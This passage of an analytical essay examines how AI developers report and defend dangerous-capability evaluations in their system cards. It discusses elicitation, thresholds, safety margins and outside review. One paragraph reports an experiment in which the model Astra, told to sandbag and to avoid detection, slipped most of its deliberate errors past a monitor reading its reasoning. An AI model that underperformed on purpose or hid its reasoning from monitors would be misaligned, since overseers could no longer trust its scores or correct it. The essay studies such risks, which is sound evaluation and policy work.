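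Developers can also make small changes to a test without explaining them. The virology test had 350 questions in the GPT-5.6 card and 322 in the Astra card. Sol answered 55.5% of the 350 correctly. It would have scored 60% if OpenAI had removed only questions it got wrong, and 52% if OpenAI had removed only questions it got right. Astra scored 55.78% on the shorter set, so the choice of questions could change a score by more than the apparent difference between the models. To get full credit under STREAM, a developer that uses only some of a test's questions must explain how it chose them.

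OpenAI has become less precise about how much time outside testers get. Its 2024 card gave the dates on which METR received each version of o1-preview. The Astra card reports that the UK AI Security Institute had a "limited amount of testing time" to study whether people could monitor the model's reasoning, and that the institute could not complete some of its tests, but it gives no dates. Testers sometimes publish the dates themselves. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that SecureBio first had access on 26 October and issued its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

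### What would have changed the verdict

OpenAI's biology thresholds are the clearest improvement on the last item in the table. To judge whether GPT-5.6 had Critical capability, the company set cutoffs for three tests and said it had consulted experts. It concluded that the model was not Critical because it had passed none of the three tests. The card shows how far the model was from each cutoff, but doesn't explain what OpenAI would have concluded if the model had passed one or two.

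For hacking, the condition is easier to infer. OpenAI gave Sol days to look for flaws in widely used, well-protected software, and the model found some promising ones but did not build a complete working attack. OpenAI treated the lack of a complete attack as evidence against a Critical rating, so building one would presumably have been strong evidence for that rating.

The reporting on AI research is vaguer. OpenAI wrote that Sol had improved "meaningfully" at finding errors in the company's own experiments but still solved only some of the difficult cases. In describing this test, OpenAI does not say what score would have pointed to a High rating. Outsiders most needed that number here, because OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 below High in this area. In November it gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement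 Tier* (2026).

Anthropic published warning thresholds for Claude 3 Opus in 2024, but by 2026 its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6's AI research capabilities depended mainly on staff impressions and a survey. Anthropic disclosed this, so readers learned more about the evidence's weaknesses, but they had less idea what result would have changed the conclusion.

OpenAI has also begun to report more of the ways its scores can mislead. For the protein-binding test on which Astra scored zero, OpenAI disclosed that some earlier checkpoints had used a test-software setting with "single_true" in its name to work out how many candidates would bind. In a hacking test, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI warned that Astra's perfect score on this test might be inflated.

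The most important of these admissions is OpenAI's conclusion that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI therefore can't treat a lack of suspicious reasoning as proof that a low score is genuine. The experiment does not show that Astra held back on the real tests, since the model was following instructions.

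OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has two sections for each area of risk, one for evaluations that the company used to assess a threshold and one for "additional informational assessments". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, wrote that system cards contain many things that look exactly as one would expect, and skipped most of them. Separate sections let other readers skip material too without missing the evidence for the rating, which matters more as cards grow longer.

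### Whether criticism caused the changes

OpenAI gives mostly practical reasons for several of the changes. It retired its older hacking tests because models had saturated them. It replaced some AI research tests because one was becoming saturated and another included problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions. It stressed the refusal-adjusted scores for Astra because the model refused more often than its predecessors. OpenAI does not mention STREAM or any public critic in these explanations.

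The pattern of changes also gives little reason to think STREAM was the main cause. STREAM covers only chemistry and biology, so its effects should be strongest there. But OpenAI gives the most detail about budgets and attempts for its hacking tests, and its descriptions of the biology question sets still include no example questions.

Other features of the newer cards do match STREAM, which calls for developers to justify their thresholds and identify tests that are not central to the verdict. OpenAI now does both for some tests. The match could be a coincidence, since both are sensible practices. It could also reflect influence that was never publicly documented, because people at AI companies were consulted before STREAM was published and the auditors sent their findings to the companies' safety teams.

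The most direct reference to an outside group is in the GPT-5.6 card, where OpenAI writes that its virology test follows "SecureBio's preferred settings", the harder of the test's two formats. An audit by Reed and colleagues had criticised OpenAI for using the easier format for o3. But SecureBio had already recommended the harder format by then, and scores in the easier one had stopped rising. OpenAI could have switched because of the audit, SecureBio's advice or the flat scores, but it does not give its reason in the card.

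The labels in the o3-mini card are stronger evidence that public criticism influenced disclosure. They appeared seven months before STREAM and a month after Mowshowitz and others complained about the o1 checkpoint, and they addressed that complaint. The timing makes it likely that the complaint prompted the labels, although OpenAI might have added them anyway.

New laws probably affected whether companies publish a card more than what they write about elicitation. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, including a summary of their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. This gives companies a strong reason not to repeat the delays of 2025. But the law does not require them to state the number of attempts or the token limit, and OpenAI began labelling versions more clearly a year before the law took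 effect.

The industry has also asked for some of the same improvements. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, recommends that reports include one example question from each benchmark, with hazardous details removed. A company that starts doing this may be following its own association rather than its critics. OpenAI's descriptions of its question sets still lack examples, which suggests that neither the Forum nor the critics have had much influence on this point.

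Precautionary classification may explain why OpenAI became more willing to publish its thresholds for High, but not why it also published those for Critical. In August 2025, when OpenAI was arguing that gpt-oss was below High in biology, it did not share its thresholds with METR. By July 2026 it was treating its models as High, so publishing the thresholds for that rating could not undermine a claim of safety. But it was still using the Critical thresholds to rule out a capability, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to them.

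The effect of private feedback is easier to trace than that of public criticism. When METR reviewed the gpt-oss study, OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations. While testing GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio found that an early variant with OpenAI's filters off rarely refused to help evade the checks on synthetic DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. In both cases the tester recorded what it asked for and what the company did. Public critics have no such record, and developers rarely explain why they added or removed a detail in a card.

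## How developers defend their evaluations

Developers seldom answer their critics point by point. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* drew 13 comments on the forum LessWrong, none from anyone who identified themselves as a developer's employee. The fullest replies come from two people who stressed that they spoke only for themselves. Rohin Shah, head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, discussed the criticisms with Rob Wiblin in December 2025 on the podcast of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, explained the changes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Readers have to piece together other defences from company documents, and outsiders have supplied some of the reasoning.

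### A margin below the danger level

Shah thinks people in AI safety put too much weight on testing each model just before release. In his view, AI progress is reasonably continuous, so results from one model put rough bounds on what the next can do. If a developer sets its alert threshold well below the level at which a model becomes dangerous, it can rely on tests of the previous model or tests from a month ago. Shah says Google DeepMind has worked this way since it first published its safety framework.

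He also sees a drawback in tying tests to a launch. Companies want to release quickly, which favors fast tests, and he concedes that his team "probably could do better" with more time. OpenAI said it had balanced speed with thoroughness and made no similar concession. Tests not tied to a launch could run longer and draw out more of a model's ability.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises that safety arguments based on evaluations often share. The first is that a model that does not show a capability in testing probably can't cause harm with it. The second is that evaluators will see warning signs before a dangerous capability arrives. Shah's continuity argument supports the second premise much more than the first, because a model's ability can grow smoothly while every test underestimates it.

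Here is a hypothetical case. Danger begins at a score of 70, and the developer sets its alert threshold at 60, which leaves a margin of 10 points. The model scores 55, so nothing happens. Someone with a better scaffold then adds 30 points, and the model reaches 85. With a possible gain of that size, any model that scores above 40 might be dangerous, so the alert threshold should have been 40 at most. If models can also gain 8 points before the next assessment, it should have been 32. In general, a developer needs

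*a* + *m* + *g* ≤ *t*,

where *a* is the alert threshold, *m* the most that better elicitation could add, *g* the growth before the next assessment and *t* the score at which danger begins.

To justify its margin, a developer would have to estimate the other three quantities. It could estimate *m* by giving a separate team a large budget, including fine-tuning, and recording how far the score rises. It could also rerun older models with the newest scaffolds to see how much users gained after release. Each test would need its own figure, since fine-tuning gpt-oss greatly changed one of its biology scores but hardly changed its hacking scores. New models would also need new figures, because stronger models can gain more from the same tools, as GPT-4 Turbo did in Project Naptime.

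For *g*, the developer could start with the largest rise it has seen between two assessments. That rise can be large even when progress is smooth. OpenAI's hacking scores rose 49 points in three months, from 27% to 76%. On a typical S-shaped curve, the same growth in ability would have taken a weaker model from 3% to only about 21%. A fixed margin in points is therefore least reliable in the middle of the scale, where many thresholds are. However, Shah expects progress to stay smooth relative to computing power and labour, but not necessarily relative to calendar time if AI starts to speed up AI research. In that case, a month-old test could be badly out of date.

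The hardest quantity to estimate is *t*. In biology, nobody yet knows what score on a written test corresponds to a real increase in danger, so a developer can't say how wide its margin is in terms of risk. The margin defence is sound in principle, but critics reply that no developer has shown its margin to be wide enough to cover weak elicitation. Even Anthropic, which had promised a specific margin, had not designed all its tests to establish it.

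### What a realistic attacker could afford

A developer could reply that it doesn't need to cover all of *m*. Attackers also have to write prompts, build scaffolds and pay for computing time, and most of them are less skilled than the developer's own staff. On this view, a score from maximum effort overstates the risk.

This defence is largely an inference from how developers describe attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) comes close to stating it in a footnote to its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, where the company says it focuses on teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors". But its example is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities. Such a team, like the attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, could do a good deal of elicitation, so the companies' own definitions give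 the defence little support.

A reader of Stein-Perlman's essay who posts as Noosphere89 made a related argument that much of the difference between test scores and real usefulness arises because current tests don't require a model to keep track of a long project or continue learning. If so, very high thresholds might be reasonable, and under-elicitation would matter less. This could be right about some tests, but it implies that the scores are poor evidence in general, so a developer that accepts the argument can't cite a low score as proof of safety. Noosphere89 also could not see why, on this view, Anthropic would consider one of its new models possibly dangerous and the other not.

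Some attackers do lack the resources for strong elicitation. Few criminals, for example, could build XBOW's agent. But many of the failures that critics found, such as stopping too early, misformatting an answer or getting only one attempt, would take almost no effort to fix. Attackers can also share what they find. If each of 1,000 people independently has a 0.5% chance of discovering a useful technique, the chance that at least one does is over 99%, and the rest can copy it. A developer that wants to rely on attackers' limited resources could publish scores at several levels of effort, so that readers can find the score for the attacker they have in mind.

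### No more capable than models already released

Meta argued in 2024 that Llama 3 posed about the same risk as other available models, and OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3. Such comparisons are attractive because developers can make them without setting a risk threshold. If people have used a similar model for months without disaster, releasing another should add little risk.

Comparing a new model with an earlier one supports a claim of safety only if the comparison is fair and the earlier model was safe. A poor setup can make the comparison unfair, and a period without attacks is weak evidence that the earlier model was safe. If a model doubled the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1% to 2%, a year without an attack would still be 98% likely, down from 99%. The two models' safeguards must also match, because a model that misusers could reach only through monitored software is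 a poor guide to the risk of one that anyone can download.

Even if each comparison is fair, small increases compound. After ten releases, each 5% more capable than the last, the newest model is 63% more capable than the one whose safety people observed. Fortune (2025) reported that Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher, raised a further objection to OpenAI's practice of learning from gradual releases. Trager said the approach works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, and he was not convinced by OpenAI's suggestion that each new system would make little difference.

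Defending an evaluation by comparison with another model works best when the model is plainly weaker than the other and the verdict on the other is well supported. Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, but Anthropic had not been able to clear Opus 4. The comparison also can't support a verdict on the first model to surpass all the others.

### When precaution makes the score unimportant

A developer that already treats a model as dangerous has a much better answer to the charge of under-elicitation, because it has promised the stronger safeguards whatever the true score is. In the card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI reported that all the models it compared scored below both the median expert (42%) and the experts' consensus score (54%) on open-ended questions about published protocols. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology anyway, as it had the rest of the GPT-5 series, so better elicitation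 on that test could not have changed the rating.

Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) describes how widely this reasoning spread. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Their safety claims then depended on safeguards, which need their own evidence. Stein-Perlman thought the protections against misuse through the companies' own services might be adequate, but saw little serious planning for theft of model weights or for misaligned models. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called OpenAI's biology safeguards a "commendable step forward" and added that the real test would be how they perform.

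Treating a model as High as a precaution doesn't answer the criticism at the next threshold, Critical, because the implied claim that the model falls below that threshold still depends on low scores. If the tests miss 30 points of ability, the error no longer matters at the High threshold but is just as serious at the Critical one. It also matters in any area where the developer takes no precaution. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI took the precautionary view in biology and hacking but stated that the model did not reach High in AI self-improvement.

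A developer could treat every model as having crossed the next threshold, but the required protections become much more burdensome at higher thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic could apply its stronger protections to Opus 4 because it had them ready. At the thresholds above that, people generally understood its old policy to require protection against government-backed hackers. Karnofsky writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models enough to have a similar effect.

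Karnofsky also describes a "grey zone" between being unable to show that a risk is low and being able to show that it is high. More than nine months after the Opus 4 decision, and despite a well-funded randomised trial, he thought there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a company that paused on such evidence would seem to be crying wolf while its competitors carried on. This is a reasonable argument against pausing unilaterally, but it is not evidence that a model is below the next threshold, and Karnofsky acknowledges that Anthropic's assessments there felt subject to "distortive pressures".

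OpenAI took precautions against Critical hacking ability in Astra before it knew whether the model had it. It tightened its security and began monitoring the model even during training and testing. Critical is OpenAI's highest threshold, so the exact hacking score now matters mostly for deciding how strong the safeguards should be. In biology, OpenAI still needed its tests to rule out Critical capability.

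### Judgement instead of fixed cut-offs

Developers also object to treating a test score as decisive. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weighs other evidence as well, and Anthropic now asks for arguments instead of fixed levels.

Karnofsky argues against rigid rules mainly because of their side effects. A rule that turns out to be wrong can divert safety staff from more useful work, encourage people to meet its letter instead of its purpose, and provoke a backlash against safety work in general. Shah says more bluntly that optimisation pressure "will always get around the rule" unless the rule is so strict that companies refuse to accept the burden. He prefers to have knowledgeable people look at the details.

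The history of these tests partly supports the developers, because a company bound to its old cut-offs would have had to keep using trivial hacking challenges and saturated tests of AI research.

Several kinds of evidence are stronger than one only if they can fail separately. Suppose each of five tests has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. All five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases if their errors are independent, but once in five if one weak scaffold causes all the errors. Under-elicitation is this kind of shared fault, so adding more tests with the same setup helps little. Testing by experts who use the model freely, or by outsiders with their own scaffolds, helps more.

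Judgement is also hard to check. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist partly trusted Anthropic's decision to release a model after reading its 120-page system card, but largely because the company might have had other, unpublished reasons. Mowshowitz identifies flexibility as the basic design principle of Anthropic's new policy. Flexibility can allow a developer to excuse a bad result as well as correct a bad threshold.

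Wiblin put a version of this worry to Shah, who replied that Google DeepMind had substantially improved its tests and its understanding of the threat from weapons between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. Shah admitted that this kind of learning is "not that easily distinguishable" from moving the goalposts. A developer could show the difference by applying each new standard to its previous model and publishing the old and new verdicts. Readers would have reason to believe the company was learning if revisions sometimes made a verdict stricter, and reason to doubt it if the newest model passed under every revision.

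Reed and colleagues recommend indicative, revisable criteria. These would keep the best part of the developers' argument, because a company that departs from its own forecast would only have to explain why.

### Details that might help attackers or competitors

Developers have good reasons to keep some details of elicitation secret. A description of the best way to draw out a model's knowledge of pathogens could serve as instructions for an attacker, and a good scaffold has commercial value. Reed and colleagues infer that these may be why companies leave out such details. OpenAI said in June 2025 that it was withholding sensitive details, but it meant details that could help people get around its safeguards. Shah comes closer to the first reason, saying that much of the information in tests for weapons of mass destruction is hazardous and that many outside evaluators probably have weaker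 security than Google.

Mowshowitz complained that Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro gave no numbers for a hacking test that was central to its verdict. The report did give a score of 11 out of 12 on another set of challenges. The model solved one of those 11 by an unintended shortcut, but it was counted because experts thought the model could probably have managed the harder route too. Shah said the unreported test was still partly under construction. He was confident that it was good enough to rule out the dangerous capability, but said that publishing details would have meant explaining every later change. Wiblin said a cynic would find this convenient.

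Shah sees the report mainly as a formal statement that the company has judged the model safe, and only secondarily as a way for others to check that judgment. He argues that full details belong in research papers, and says that policy specialists who told him they valued the details in Google's reports had usually not heard of the papers. He also refuses to spend staff time on disclosures that only signal commitment to safety. His points about effort are fair, and a paper is a better place to explain how a test works. But Shah accepts that papers appear well after a test first influences decisions. By then the model is public, and the paper may not explain why the company released it.

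Neither danger nor effort explains why developers omit details as basic as the number of attempts, the token limit and the version tested. These details would teach an attacker almost nothing, and developers already have them in their records. If a test is unfinished, a developer can report a provisional score with a warning. Developers have good reason to keep hazardous questions, particular prompts and the design of a valuable scaffold secret, but they can still report how much the prompts and scaffold raised the score.

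### Letting a third party attest

Reed and colleagues propose that when some details should stay secret, the developer show everything to an independent body, which would check that the elicitation followed best practice and say so publicly. Some developers and their staff like the general idea of outside review. Shah considers outside auditors who can see the questions and the grading far more useful than published scores, since a reader can do little with "10 out of 12". He also named Stein-Perlman's site, AI Lab Watch, as his favourite safety scorecard. Anthropic aims to have credible, independent outsiders review its Risk Reports, and thinks third parties should eventually decide whether developers' arguments for safety are adequate.

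METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are the nearest precedent for attestation. METR had access to unpublished material, so it could say that the redactions were appropriate. It also found a counting error and a weak survey that the public could not have assessed. The reviews are good evidence that attestation can work without putting secrets at risk.

The proposal's weak part is its promise to check "best practice", because a team can follow every accepted practice and still miss 30 points of performance. A new model may respond to a technique nobody has tried. A useful attestation would cover the result as well as the procedure. The reviewer could state how much the last round of elicitation raised the score, how much more it would have to rise to reach the threshold, and whether any withheld result contradicts the verdict. The reviewer would also need logs and some chance to rerun tests.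 METR's checklist for OpenAI produced useful assurances, but METR had to take them on trust.

Independence depends on who chooses the reviewer and who can stop publication. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers, which is better than leaving the choice to management alone. The company should also announce each review before it starts, so it can't quietly drop an unfavourable one, and the reviewer should be free to publish at least a one-line verdict. Shah's worry about security is manageable if reviewers work on the developer's premises, but this does not solve the shortage of qualified reviewers.

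Wiblin compared the arrangement to central banks, whose experts oversee commercial banks for a public that can't follow the details, and Shah said this was almost exactly the model he wanted. But bank supervisors can demand documents and impose penalties, while a voluntary reviewer sees only what the company agrees to show. Shah was unsure whether anything stronger was politically possible.
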